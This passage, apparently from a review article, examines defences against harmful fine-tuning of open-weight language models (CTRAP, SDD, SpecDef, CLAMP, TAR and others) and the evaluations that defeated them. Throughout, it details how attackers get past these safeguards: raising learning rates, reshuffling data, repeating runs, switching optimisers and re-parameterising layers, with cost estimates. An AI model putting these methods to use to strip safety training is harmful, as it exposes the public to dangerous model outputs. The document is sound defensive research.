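where g_K is the gradient of the collapse loss. Training therefore favours weights where the harmful and collapse gradients point the same way, so that a step towards harmful answers is also a step towards "error". This resembles SEAM with the sign reversed, but it largely avoids the problem of the small capability gradient. A working model is nowhere near a minimum of K. As with harmful answers in a refusing model, the low probability of "error" makes the slope steep.

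The trap still depends on a single simulated step. With 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B had a harmful score of 2.2 at s = 0.1, but 12.2 at s = 0.01 and 10.8 at s = 0.5, close to the 13.0 of a model with ordinary safety training. Yi and colleagues used s = 0.1 for all three models they tested, so s may not need retuning for each model. CTRAP took 2.9 times as long as ordinary safety training.

The two losses also conflict. If the model gives "error" a probability of 0.9 at some point in a harmful answer, it can give the correct next word at most 0.1, so the harmful loss there is at least 2.3. Further harmful training should therefore lower the probability of "error" again, at least on text like the attacker's. Harmful training and "error" outputs can coexist for a while because training always supplies the correct preceding words, whereas a model writing its own answer has to continue from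 its own mistakes. One of CTRAP's sample answers begins "There are no" and then repeats "error" to the end.

Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP for fine-tuning services, but the defence is applied entirely before release. They attacked it with LoRA, using 100 to 500 harmful examples and 20 passes through the data. With 500 examples, the harmful score was 1.6 for Qwen2-7B and 11.3 for Gemma2-9B, compared with 36.7 and 65.5 after ordinary safety training. Accuracy on three harmless fine-tuning tasks was about the same as without the defence.

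The defence worked less well on Llama-2-7B. The first version of the CTRAP paper (2025) reports harmful scores of 2.7, 12.8 and 30.7 after training on 300, 400 and 500 examples, compared with 36.4, 44.0 and 52.6 for the ordinary model. The number of training steps also rose from about 600 to 1,000, so either increase could explain the higher scores. The same version describes collapse as a way to stop attackers "irrespective of the attack's intensity", but on this model the protection weakened quickly as the attack grew. The main results include no capability scores after harmful training. The evidence for collapse comes from the sample answers and from K, which fell during harmful fine-tuning but stayed stable during harmless fine-tuning.

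### Fluent answers to the wrong question

SDD, short for self-degraded defense, needs neither a simulated attack nor any harmful answers. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SDD*, pair about 8,000 harmful prompts with good answers to unrelated questions, so that a request for help with bullying might receive a short biography of a novelist. A check on the similarity of prompt and answer removes pairs that might accidentally be relevant. The defender then minimises the average of

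−ln p(y | x)

over harmful prompts x and irrelevant answers y. This is ordinary supervised training.

Harmful training raises the probability of harmful answers, so it must lower the probability of the model's previous answers. These are refusals in an ordinary safe model, but fluent and useful text in a model defended with SDD. Chen, Lu and colleagues argue that suppressing such text damages the model's general ability.

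The weak point is that the probabilities depend on the prompt. The attacker needs to make instructions for brewing coffee less likely as an answer to a question about bombs, but this doesn't require making the model worse at answering questions about coffee. The model could learn to match answers to questions again, as it did before the defence.

The accompanying theorem doesn't close this gap. It shows that, in a simplified linear model, harmful training can reduce general accuracy in some settings where the original model has more useful features and fewer misleading ones than a model that is nearly optimal for the attacker's task. The theorem doesn't cover irrelevant answers, and an ordinary safe model could meet the same condition.

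The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. After attacks with 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples, none of the answers from Llama-2-7B-chat defended with SDD received the highest harm rating, compared with 50, 80 and 80 per cent for the undefended model. The measure counts only the worst rating, so some of the defended model's answers may still have been harmful. When SDD was applied to the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no prior safety training, between 15 and 21 per cent of answers still received the highest harm rating.

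Harmful training lowered the defended chat model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 47.0 to 29.3 per cent, and on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33.0 to 13.8. Harmless fine-tuning slightly raised both. The comparison doesn't include an undefended model given the same harmful training, so it doesn't show how much of the drop SDD caused. In SEAM's tests, attacks barely changed the capability of undefended models, which suggests that SDD caused much of the drop. Chen, Lu and colleagues also report protection when the attacker used 20 times as much data as the defender.

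### Whether spending more helps the attacker

Yi and colleagues justify collapse by testing RepNoise and another method that suppresses harmful answers. Both slowed an attack on Llama-2-7B at first, but after about 400 steps the harmful loss was roughly as low as an undefended model's. They attribute this to the model's general ability to learn, which these defences leave intact. Wang and colleagues similarly object that earlier defences make an attack harder, but harmful gradients still lead to a harmful model.

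Collapse is meant to stop attackers from succeeding by training for longer. If every harmful step also reduces capability, extra steps only make the model worse. To test whether the damage lasts, Wang and colleagues tried to repair a collapsed SEAM model by training it on 10,000 examples for 50 passes. They tried harmless, harmful and mixed data, but none of it repaired the model, and capability never exceeded 25.8 per cent.

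But an attacker doesn't need to repair the collapsed model, because the original download is still intact. A collapse wastes one run, and the attacker can pay the same amount for another with a different learning rate, different data or an earlier stopping point. At roughly one cent per step, the price used earlier, a 250-step run costs $2.50 and a hundred of them cost $250. The defence therefore has to make the model collapse before it becomes useful on every run the attacker can afford. SEAM's tests already include a few runs where the defence failed to do this.

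## Bounds meant to hold for the whole of training

A guarantee for the whole of training has to cover every step of every run the attacker is able to carry out. It could be a proof that no run succeeds in fewer than N steps, but this gives no protection against an attacker who can train for N steps or more. Or it could combine a proof that no run, however long, moves the model further than some distance B from a known point with evidence that no model within that distance is both harmful and capable. This second kind of guarantee would hold whatever the attacker's compute budget.

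Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to make harmful training extremely slow, then proved that an informed attacker can undo the slowdown. In *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, Sarker, Ibn Abdul Hakim and colleagues (2026) tried to make the attacker's steps shrink so quickly that they add up to only a short distance.

### Three ways to slow an attacker

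Rosati, Zeng and colleagues start from a standard result about gradient descent. Suppose the gradient changes at a rate of at most ℓ, and the released weights are a distance D from a stationary point. With a learning rate of 1/ℓ, the gradient falls to length ε within

(ℓD/ε)²

steps. The formula suggests that a defender could slow the attacker by increasing the distance D or the constant ℓ. A further option is to place the weights in a minimum with high harmful loss, so that gradient descent never leaves.

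They are sceptical about such minima. Random matrix theory suggests that these minima are rare in deep networks and may not always exist, searching for one is computationally intractable, and training with added noise can escape them. However, the intractability results concern the worst case, and a defender who shapes the loss has more freedom than someone searching a fixed one. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* shapes the loss by penalising progress over several harmful steps, which is meant to trap the attacker in a poor minimum. It reports more resistance than defences that only change the curvature.

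Increasing the distance from the starting weights to weights that solve the new task looks less promising. Fine-tuning usually starts close to such weights, and defences that used gradient ascent to increase the distance did not work. This fits an experiment by Lu and colleagues in which a model became harmful after moving at most about 0.9 units.

That leaves ℓ, which is at least as large as the largest curvature of the loss. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues therefore try to raise the curvature.

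### Curvature and the condition number

High curvature in one direction can slow progress in another. Take the loss

½(h₁x² + h₂y²),

where h₁ is the larger curvature. As before, the learning rate has to stay below 2/h₁. At a rate of 1/h₁, each step reduces y by only a fraction h₂/h₁. With h₂ = 1 and h₁ = 10, y halves in about 7 steps. With h₁ = 1,000,000, it takes about 693,000.

The delay depends on the ratio h₁/h₂, known as the condition number. Multiplying the whole loss by 1,000 would multiply every curvature and the gradient by 1,000, so the attacker could divide the learning rate by 1,000 and follow the same trajectory.

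Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, based a defence on this ratio. In their theory, the released model is a linear map θ that turns inputs into features, and the attacker trains only a linear classifier on those features, using squared error. The matrix θᵀKθ describes the curvature of the attacker's loss, where K = XᵀX summarises how the attacker's inputs X vary. The defender looks for a θ that gives this matrix a high condition number on harmful data and a low one on the data the model is meant for.

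Suppose K is diagonal, with entries 100 and 1 for harmless inputs, which vary mostly along the first axis, and 1 and 100 for harmful inputs, which vary mostly along the second. Both condition numbers start at 100. A map that shrinks the first axis to a tenth of its size lowers the harmless condition number to 1 and raises the harmful one to 10,000. But if both kinds of input have the same K, every θ gives them the same condition number and the defence can't work. This may be a serious obstacle for chatbots, because harmful and harmless requests are both ordinary language.

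On house-price data, the method raised the condition number 19-fold for the task it was meant to block and cut it to about a twentieth for the permitted task. The effects were smaller on image networks, which the theory doesn't cover. With car photographs as the "harmful" task, the condition number rose 2.4-fold for ResNet18, and the network's accuracy on its original task fell from 68.2 to 62.4 per cent. The method worked better on a vision transformer, where the condition number rose 7.9-fold with no loss of accuracy.

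Even in the linear theory, this defence can only delay an attacker. If θ is invertible, the lowest loss the attacker can reach is the same as without the defence. The attacker can also skip gradient descent and solve the least-squares problem directly with standard linear algebra, unless the condition number is so high that rounding errors spoil the answer.

### How SpecDef raises curvature

SpecDef, the defence that Rosati, Zeng and colleagues propose, raises the curvature of a trained model without changing its outputs. A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are the stretch factors. SpecDef multiplies the largest few by a number α and inserts an extra layer that shrinks the same directions by a factor of α, so the two changes cancel.

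In the product model, whose loss is ½(ab − 1)², the weights (1, 1) and (1000, 0.001) give identical outputs. The largest curvature at each point is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about a million at (1000, 0.001), so the highest stable learning rate falls from 1 to two millionths.

For real networks, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues prove a lower bound on the largest curvature. Parts of the matrix of second derivatives have the form ABC, where B is one of the model's weight matrices. The largest curvature is then at least

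σ(A) · σ₁(B) · σ(C) · cos φ₁ · cos φ₂,

where σ₁(B) is the largest singular value of B, which SpecDef controls, σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of the other two factors, and the cosines measure how well the factors line up. If one of the cosines is zero, the bound is useless. It is also a point guarantee, since it describes the curvature at a given setting of the weights.

SpecDef relies on there being a minimum useful learning rate, below which updates are too small to have any effect in practice, and aims to make every higher rate unstable. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues put this minimum at about one millionth for many language models. Part of their evidence is that runs at lower rates never reached the target within 510 steps, which doesn't show whether longer runs would reach it.

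### What SpecDef achieved

The main test used a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had undergone unlearning of hazardous biology. SpecDef changed 25 singular values in each of five layers. Without SpecDef, an attacker restored 60 per cent accuracy on biosecurity questions in 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With α = 10,000, every run diverged at every learning rate, on average after 13 steps or fewer. Before any attack, SpecDef changed the model's scores on general benchmarks by at most one percentage point, even with α at one billion.

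Here, "diverged" means the model's perplexity on ordinary text doubled. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the loss rose by ln 2, or about 0.69. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues stopped each run at that point and counted it as a success for the defence. The model was clearly worse by then, but the test doesn't show whether more training at a lower learning rate would have repaired it.

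Smaller multipliers may help the attacker. When Rosati, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples at the lowest learning rate, the undefended model took 293 steps to pass the 60 per cent harmfulness threshold. With a multiplier of α = 1,000, the three defended runs ended after 33 steps on average, with harmfulness at 67 per cent. Not all of these were successful attacks, because at least one run had diverged and the classifier sometimes mistakes garbled text for harmful text. But the researchers expect small multipliers to speed up the attack somewhat, because they also enlarge the gradients. Of the multipliers tried in this setting, only one million made every run diverge.

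Low learning rates were another weak point. In tests on the image generator Stable Diffusion, the attacker tried to restore a painting style that the developer had removed. With α = 10,000, the protection disappeared at the two lowest of the five learning rates tested, but with α = 1,000,000 it held at all five.

SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, because it raises the curvature for every kind of data. Using it would defeat much of the purpose of releasing a model for others to adapt.

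### Optimisers that correct for curvature

An attacker could try an optimiser designed for badly curved losses. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, which shortens the step in sharp directions and lengthens it in flat ones. On the loss ½(h₁x² + h₂y²), it reaches the minimum in one step, whatever the condition number. But a model with 8 billion parameters has about 6 × 10¹⁹ second derivatives, so practical optimisers have to approximate the matrix.

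Sophia and AdaHessian estimate only the curvature along each parameter. Muon takes the running average of the gradient for each weight matrix and discards its singular values but keeps its singular directions, so it moves about equally far along each of them.

None of these optimisers defeated SpecDef at large multipliers in the biology test. All runs diverged with Sophia at α = 1,000, AdaHessian at α = 10,000 and Muon at α = 100,000. But at α = 1,000, Muon reached the target at one learning rate in 140 steps on average, fewer than the 316 it needed on the undefended model.

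Rosati, Zeng and colleagues use a small network, for which they could compute every second derivative, to explain why Sophia and AdaHessian fail. SpecDef's sharpest curvature came from interactions between parameters, which these optimisers ignore. They also ran Newton's method on this network, but the result is weak evidence because the method was already doing badly on the task, with 62.5 per cent accuracy before SpecDef and 62.1 per cent after.

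They also argue that SpecDef often slows exact Newton's method, because it makes the curvature change faster, which worsens the method's standard convergence bound. Like the bound for gradient descent, though, this one guarantees only a minimum speed of convergence.

Sophia and AdaHessian often worked better than Adam against earlier defences, so a defence tested only with Adam may be weaker than it looks.

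### Steps that suffice and steps that are necessary

(ℓD/ε)² steps are always enough. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues derive this by showing that after k steps the smallest gradient so far is at most ℓD/√k, then choosing k so that this bound equals ε. They describe the result as a lower bound on the number of steps, but a run can finish sooner. Only a bound on the number of steps needed would limit an attacker. Raising ℓ increases the number of steps that guarantees the attacker success, but it doesn't guarantee that an attacker who takes fewer steps will fail.

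The same is true of the bound that Zheng and colleagues use. For a condition number of one million, it guarantees that the squared distance to the minimum shrinks by at least one part in a million per step. Reducing it a thousandfold then takes at most about 6.9 million steps. On the loss ½(1,000,000x² + y²), a run that starts at (0, 1) needs about 3.5 million steps, while one that starts at (1, 0) reaches the minimum in one step.

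In the product model, raising the curvature can speed up training. At (1000, 0.0005), the output is half the attacker's target. One step with a learning rate of one millionth leads to (1000, 0.001), where the loss is almost exactly zero. The balanced version of the same model, with a and b both about 0.71, needs three steps at a learning rate of 0.5 to get within about 0.1 per cent of the target. The stretched model is harder to train only for an attacker who can't find, or can't use, the right learning rate. A large network also has many directions that SpecDef doesn't stretch, and training makes slow progress along those at such a low rate, which is probably why the defence works as well as it does.

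The formula also measures success by the length of a gradient, ε, whereas an attacker wants a low harmful loss. On the plateau 1/(1 + eˣ), the gradient at x = −12 is only about 0.000006, so a run that starts there satisfies almost any ε at step zero, even though the model still refuses.

Optimisation theory does contain true lower bounds. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) studies deterministic methods that use only first-order information, such as gradients. If a loss is known only to have a gradient that changes at a limited rate, no such method can guarantee reaching a gradient of length ε in fewer than about 1/ε² steps. If the curvature also changes at a limited rate, the lower bound falls to about 1/ε^(12/7), and for arbitrarily smooth losses to about 1/ε^(8/5). For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, the bounds are about 1,000,000, 139,000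 and 63,000 steps.

These theorems guarantee that each method is slow on at least one loss in the class, but a defender needs a particular model on which every method available to the attacker is slow. A bound of that kind must restrict what the attacker knows, because for any model there is a method that jumps straight to harmful weights. The attacker can't use that method because they don't know where those weights are.

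A bound for one named algorithm is more realistic. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (2017) describes work constructing losses on which common algorithms, such as gradient descent and Newton's method, are slow. A similar proof for a defended language model would be an attack-relative certificate, because it wouldn't cover an attacker who switched to another algorithm.

### The limit theorem

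Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also prove a theorem that counts against their own defence. Let M be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in the defended model. An attacker who knows how the defence works can reduce this to

M^(1/k)

without changing the model's outputs, at the price of a model with up to k times as many layers. If M is one million, a model twice as deep brings the largest singular value down to 1,000, and a model six times as deep brings it down to 10.

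Each time the defender makes M another thousand times larger, the attacker's effort rises only by the same amount. Adding more curvature therefore can't keep the attack infeasible for long, and very large multipliers eventually exceed the limits of computer arithmetic.

Undoing SpecDef on a small model took only modest extra resources. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues applied the defence to every layer of SmolLM2, a 360-million-parameter model that an attacker can otherwise make harmful within ten steps. Undoing a multiplier of 100,000 took about four times as many parameters as the defended model had, and undoing ten million took about ten times as many. At the larger multiplier, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. Similar increases would be a real obstacle for a hobbyist with a large model. The researchers accept that this overhead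 deters only attackers with little skill or money.

A companion theorem supports their claim that this attack applies to every defence of the same type. It assumes that the inputs are bounded and that the activation functions, the non-linear functions between layers, have slopes and curvatures of at most about one. It also assumes that the defence leaves the outputs nearly unchanged and can raise the curvature without limit. Under these assumptions, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit, so the attacker knows to look there. The proof covers plain feed-forward networks, and Rosati, Zeng and colleagues argue that standard transformers satisfy similar conditions.

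An upper bound on the number of steps needed to reach a small gradient helps the attacker but not the defender. Lowering the curvature lowers this bound, so the attacker can be sure that fewer steps will be enough. A small gradient doesn't guarantee a harmful model, but in the experiments training did recover once the attacker had reduced the singular values far enough.

### Defences that don't work through curvature

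At one point Rosati, Zeng and colleagues extend their conclusion to any method that maximises training time for unsafe objectives. Their theorems don't support a claim that broad. The researchers identify the available methods from the formula (ℓD/ε)², which doesn't determine how long an actual run takes. The plateau is a counterexample because its curvature never exceeds 0.1, yet gradient descent takes far longer when the released model starts further back on it. Excess curvature is therefore not the problem an attacker needs to solve there.

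Elsewhere, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues are more careful, and say that their framework does not rule out earlier defences such as RepNoise and TAR as a class. They examined the weights of these defences and found singular values much like those of the undefended model, with none above about 15. The defences seem instead to flatten the loss for particular harmful data. That flatness has its own weaknesses, but the limit theorem doesn't establish them. The theorem also has little bearing on a model that never learned the dangerous material, since high curvature isn't what stops such a model from answering.

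### A limit on how far the attacker can move

Sarker and colleagues' defence, CLAMP, tries to limit how far harmful training can move the weights by making the updates contract, so that each is smaller than the last.

Write T(ω) for the weights after one update from ω. The update is a contraction on some region if

‖T(ω) − T(ω′)‖ ≤ c‖ω − ω′‖

for every pair of points in the region, with c below 1. Applied to two neighbouring points on the same run, this means that each step is at most c times as long as the one before. If the last simulated step has length u, all the steps after it add up to at most

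u + cu + c²u + … = u/(1 − c).

If the last step is 0.01, the remaining movement is at most 0.2 when c = 0.95 and at most 10 when c = 0.999.

PaperNotes' summary of the CLAMP paper, a third-party account, explains how the method turns this distance into a limit on the harmful loss. If B is the remaining distance and g is the gradient at the end of the simulated attack, the loss can fall by at most

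‖g‖B + ½ℓB².

With a gradient of length 0.1 and ℓ = 1, the limit is 0.04 for B = 0.2 and 51 for B = 10. A limit of 51 is useless because even a model that guesses at random has a loss of about 12.

CLAMP trains the released weights to keep the sum of two drops in loss small: the drop during the simulated attack and the predicted drop after it. Further penalties push the estimate of c below a target, raise the curvature along the attacker's path and keep the harmful loss high at release.

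This is the right kind of bound for a defender because, if its premises hold, no amount of further training takes the attacker out of the region. But contraction alone doesn't protect the model, since ordinary training also contracts as it settles into a good solution. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, each step multiplies the size of a small displacement along a direction of curvature h by |1 − ηh|. Contraction therefore requires curvature between zero and 2/η in every direction. A run that stays in such a region heads for a single minimum, which protects the model only if the harmful loss there is high. CLAMP is in effect a way to build the kind of minimum that Rosati, Zeng and colleagues consider rare and hard to find.

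Contraction in every direction may be impossible near a minimum in many networks. In the product model, every point with ab = 1 is a minimum. Training that starts at one of these points stays there, so two neighbouring minima never get closer together and c can't be below 1. LoRA also trains a product, BA, and different choices of B and A can give the same product. The sum above requires only that the steps of the actual run shrink. This condition is easier to satisfy, but the resulting limit applies only to that run.

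### Testing the contraction premise

According to PaperNotes, CLAMP estimates c by nudging the weights slightly in a few directions at the end of the simulated attack. For each direction, it applies one update with and without the nudge, then divides the gap between the two results by the size of the nudge. For small nudges, the true c at that point is the largest such ratio over all directions, so testing only a few can underestimate c but not overestimate it.

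The error can be large. Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters, and each update shrinks displacements to 0.9 of their size in every direction except one, where they grow by 5 per cent. A random probe would estimate c at almost exactly 0.9, implying that a run whose last step was 0.01 can move at most another 0.1. But if the next step has a component of just 0.0001 in the growing direction, the run moves 0.26 in that direction within 100 steps and about 35 within 200, provided the growth continues. Even when the true value of c is below 1, small errors in the estimate matter, because the limit on further movement is ten times larger for c = 0.999 than for c = 0.99.

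The value of c also depends on the optimiser and the learning rate. Lowering the rate doesn't help an attacker who uses plain gradient descent in such a region. The steps get shorter, but c moves closer to 1, so the limit stays at about the length of the gradient divided by the smallest curvature. Raising the rate can help because c can rise above 1, and the run may then leave the region, though it may also wreck the model. For example, if the curvatures lie between 0.5 and 1, c is 0.95 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 1.5 at a rate of 2.5. With Adam, the steps don't have to shrink as the gradient does.

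The bound applies only where the contraction holds, but the contraction can itself keep the run in that region. If c is at most 0.95 everywhere within 0.2 of the simulated endpoint, and the next step is at most 0.01, the run can never leave. The defender would have to establish this limit on c for the whole region, but the probes start from a single point. An attacker with different data may also end up somewhere else. PaperNotes lists the local assumptions and adaptive optimisers among the method's open problems.

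### How CLAMP performed

CLAMP held up better in long attacks than condition-number immunization did. PaperNotes reports how far the attacker's accuracy on the car photographs fell short of what the same training achieved on an undefended model. With condition-number immunization, the shortfall was 7.9 per cent after 10 passes through the data and 1.6 per cent after 50. With CLAMP, it was 29.4 per cent after 10 passes and 24.5 per cent after 50. For image generation, where the measure is the difference between the generated images, CLAMP's score rose from 25.2 in the shorter attack to 28.6 in the longer one, while the condition-number method gave no protection in either.

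A defence that only slows training should fade in this way. In Zheng and colleagues' test on car photographs, the condition number of ResNet18 rose 2.4-fold, which five times as much training more than offsets. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* also warns that protection based on the condition number may not last. CLAMP's advantage is substantial, but after 50 passes the attacker still reached about three quarters of the undefended accuracy.

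On language models, CLAMP barely beat Booster, which simulates a single harmful step. PaperNotes reports failure rates, where higher is better for the defender, of 31.75 per cent for CLAMP and 29.52 for Booster on Mistral 7B, and 26.4 against 25.4 on Llama 3.2 1B. If the limit on movement worked as intended, CLAMP should have a much larger lead over a one-step defence, at least in long attacks. PaperNotes gives scores at two attack lengths only for image classification and image generation, so CLAMP has yet to be shown to withstand longer attacks on language models.

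## What happens when the attacker trains longer

Most of the results so far come from the developers of each defence, who also decided how long the attack ran. When a model is openly released, a local guarantee fails only if the attacker has the resources to train beyond the region it covers. Several research groups have since tested existing defences with more steps, higher learning rates or repeated attempts, and their results show how much training is needed to overcome these defences.

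### Early warnings

In 2024, Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues warned that existing defences stop working when the user trains with a high learning rate or makes many passes through the data. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B as a fine-tuning service would, using school mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, which made up a fifth of the data. At the lowest of five learning rates, the harmful score was 46.5 with Vaccine, 52.5 with RepNoise and 52.8 with ordinary safety training. At a rate 100 times higher, the scores were 79.4, 79.0 and 80.1. A service could not fix this by forbidding high learning rates, because the undefended model solved only 4.3 per cent of the mathematics problems when trained at the lowest rate, compared with 23.1 per cent at the higher one.

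These experiments support the warning about learning rates better than the one about longer training. After a single pass, the harmful score was already 75.8 with Vaccine, against 76.5 without it, so further passes had almost no protection to remove. Lisa, a defence that a provider applies during fine-tuning by alternating between the user's data and refusals, did weaken, and the harmful score rose from 54.8 after five passes to 71.5 after ten. But the model's accuracy in mathematics also rose, from 4.5 to 21.7 per cent, which suggests that Lisa had kept the model safe mainly by stopping it from learning.

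Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran the published tests of RepNoise and TAR on the developers' released models. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always presented the examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, changed nothing else and ran each attack five times. They used three learning rates, and at the two highest, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

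Qi and colleagues ran three 1,000-step attacks from the original TAR paper five times each. TAR's developers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on biosecurity questions to about 45 per cent. In the repeat runs, the best result for each attack passed 60 per cent, close to the model's accuracy before TAR.

Attacks on both defences also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' own training programs with a widely used standard one. A learning-rate schedule with a gentler start made the attack on TAR succeed consistently. Under the original schedule, the training loss had spiked in the first few steps, probably because the gradients were very large.

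None of these attacks on TAR was longer than the ones it had apparently survived. An attacker can spend a budget on several runs instead of one long one. If a run succeeds with probability p, at least one of n independent runs succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

and the attacker needs 1/p runs on average. Suppose a defence defeats four out of five 1,000-step runs, so that p = 0.2. Ten runs then succeed with probability 0.89, and the average cost of a success is 5,000 steps, or about $50 at the rough price of a cent per step used earlier. An average score over several runs would make this defence look much stronger than it is.

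According to Qi and colleagues, TAR was claimed to resist attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, as published at a conference in 2025, claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

### Six defences over 3,375 steps

The most systematic test of longer training is in the October 2026 version of Zloczower and colleagues' paper. They tested Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and a form of sharpness-aware unlearning adapted to protect refusals, each on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr). They trained the defended models, and an undefended copy of each chat model, on 9,000 harmful examples with no harmless data mixed in. Each run made three passes through the data, or 3,375 steps, which would cost about $34 at a cent per step. They used three learning rates, for a total of 72 defended runs and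 12 undefended ones.

Each run produced 21 saved copies of the model, close together at first and further apart later. StrongREJECT, an automated judge, scored each copy's answers to 1,000 new harmful questions on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how useful the answers would be to the person asking. Capability was the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference after three passes.

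The attacker did not always have to give up capability, either. With Vaccine on Llama-2, at the highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and capability from 0.451 to 0.537.

CTRAP's result on Zephyr counts against the idea that longer training only makes a self-destructing model worse. CTRAP is meant to reduce an attacked model to repeating one word. At the highest learning rate, however, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, and although capability fell from 0.574 to 0.501, the model did not collapse. This is consistent with the conflict between CTRAP's two losses described earlier, which causes further harmful training to undo the collapse.

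The one clear exception was VAA on Zephyr, which kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 at all three learning rates. However, the defence had lowered the model's capability to 0.425 before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary Zephyr, and capability ended at 0.378 at the highest rate. Few developers would want to release a model that had lost so much capability.

On Qwen3 at the highest rate, VAA's harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241. Capability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, about the level of guessing on a four-choice test. An attacker would keep a copy of the model from near the harmfulness peak, so the attack's success depends on how capable the model was then, which can't be determined from the final scores.

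In most defended runs, harmfulness started to rise during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. The attack was therefore severe as well as long. Booster's main test had used 100 harmful examples, while this attack had used all 9,000 by step 1,125. Until then, every update also added new examples, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more steps from the effect of more data. PATCHER's tests suggest that new examples do more damage than repeated ones. An attacker can easily use both more steps and more data, because large harmful datasets are public.

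The experiment has other limits. Each run used a single random seed, though Qi and colleagues had shown that the seed can decide the outcome, and all the runs used one dataset and one training objective. Zloczower and colleagues also chose the settings of four defences using the same capability questions on which they later reported results. The results are consistent with their view that continued training moves the model out of the region the defence covers, but the tests measured the models' answers, not how far the weights had moved.

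More importantly, they tested none of the defences trained against many simulated attack steps, such as TAR, which seem most likely to withstand a long attack.

### Steps to a fixed target

TAR appears in a comparison that Rosati, Zeng and colleagues published in February 2026. They trained defended versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on biosecurity material until each version answered 60 per cent of a set of questions correctly or had trained for 510 steps. The table gives the average number of steps over three runs. ELM is an unlearning method with no special protection against retraining.

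| Model | Learning rate 1 (lowest) | 5 | 8 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| RepNoise | not in 510 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| Sharpness-aware unlearning | not in 510 | 73 | 46 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | not in 510 | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, the TAR model's accuracy was still only 30.7 per cent after 510 steps, while the undefended model reached the target in 93. At the other four rates, attacks on TAR succeeded within 66 to 126 steps. This was three to seven times as long as for the undefended model, so TAR does delay the attacker. But a developer who tested only the lowest rate would have reported almost complete protection.

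Part of the delay could come from TAR's lower starting point. The undefended model began at 48.2 per cent and had to gain about 12 percentage points to reach the target, whereas TAR began at 29 per cent and had to gain 31. ELM is a fairer comparison because it started even lower, at 20.4 per cent, yet it reached the target in 20 to 33 steps at the four higher rates. TAR took two and a half to four times as long at those rates, so most of its delay seems to be real resistance to training.

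RepNoise added little time at most of the higher rates. Sharpness-aware unlearning roughly doubled the time at three of them and multiplied it by six at the highest. The test seems to have measured accuracy every 10 steps, so ratios to the undefended model's 10 steps are rough.

Averages can also mislead here. Attacks on another unlearning method, at the second-lowest rate, took 223 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 248. These figures are consistent with two runs that succeeded after about 80 steps and one that never reached the target before the limit. An attacker who could make three attempts would care most about the runs that took about 80 steps.

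### Searching for the strongest attack

The comparisons above try a handful of settings, while *TamperBench* automates the search. It tries 40 configurations for each pair of model and attack. It keeps the most harmful result for which the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general knowledge test, has dropped by no more than a tenth from its level before the attack. It covers 21 models and nine kinds of attack, including harmful fine-tuning, harmless fine-tuning and changes to the model's activations.

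The limit on lost capability matters because, without it, a search for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning produced a model whose MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 59 to 18 per cent. Even with the limit, each of the 21 models had at least one attack that raised its StrongREJECT score above 0.74.

Five of the 21 were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each released by the developers of its defence. Of these, *TamperBench* reports a clear reduction in the worst case only for TAR, where it was 0.12. However, TAR scored about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended model. Eight points of that drop came from answers that did not follow the required format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

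The benchmark's developers also implemented seven published defences themselves and applied each to three models, using the settings the original papers recommended. With Booster, SDD and two others, average harmfulness after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

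Llama models defended with T-Vaccine or a defence called CTRL scored 0.70 or more for harmfulness after attack, but the defences had already cut their MMLU-Pro accuracy from 38–46 per cent to 7–9 per cent. The capability limit compares each model with its own score before the attack, so it can't exclude a model for damage the defence had already done. Such a model may be of little use to an attacker, even with a high harmfulness score.

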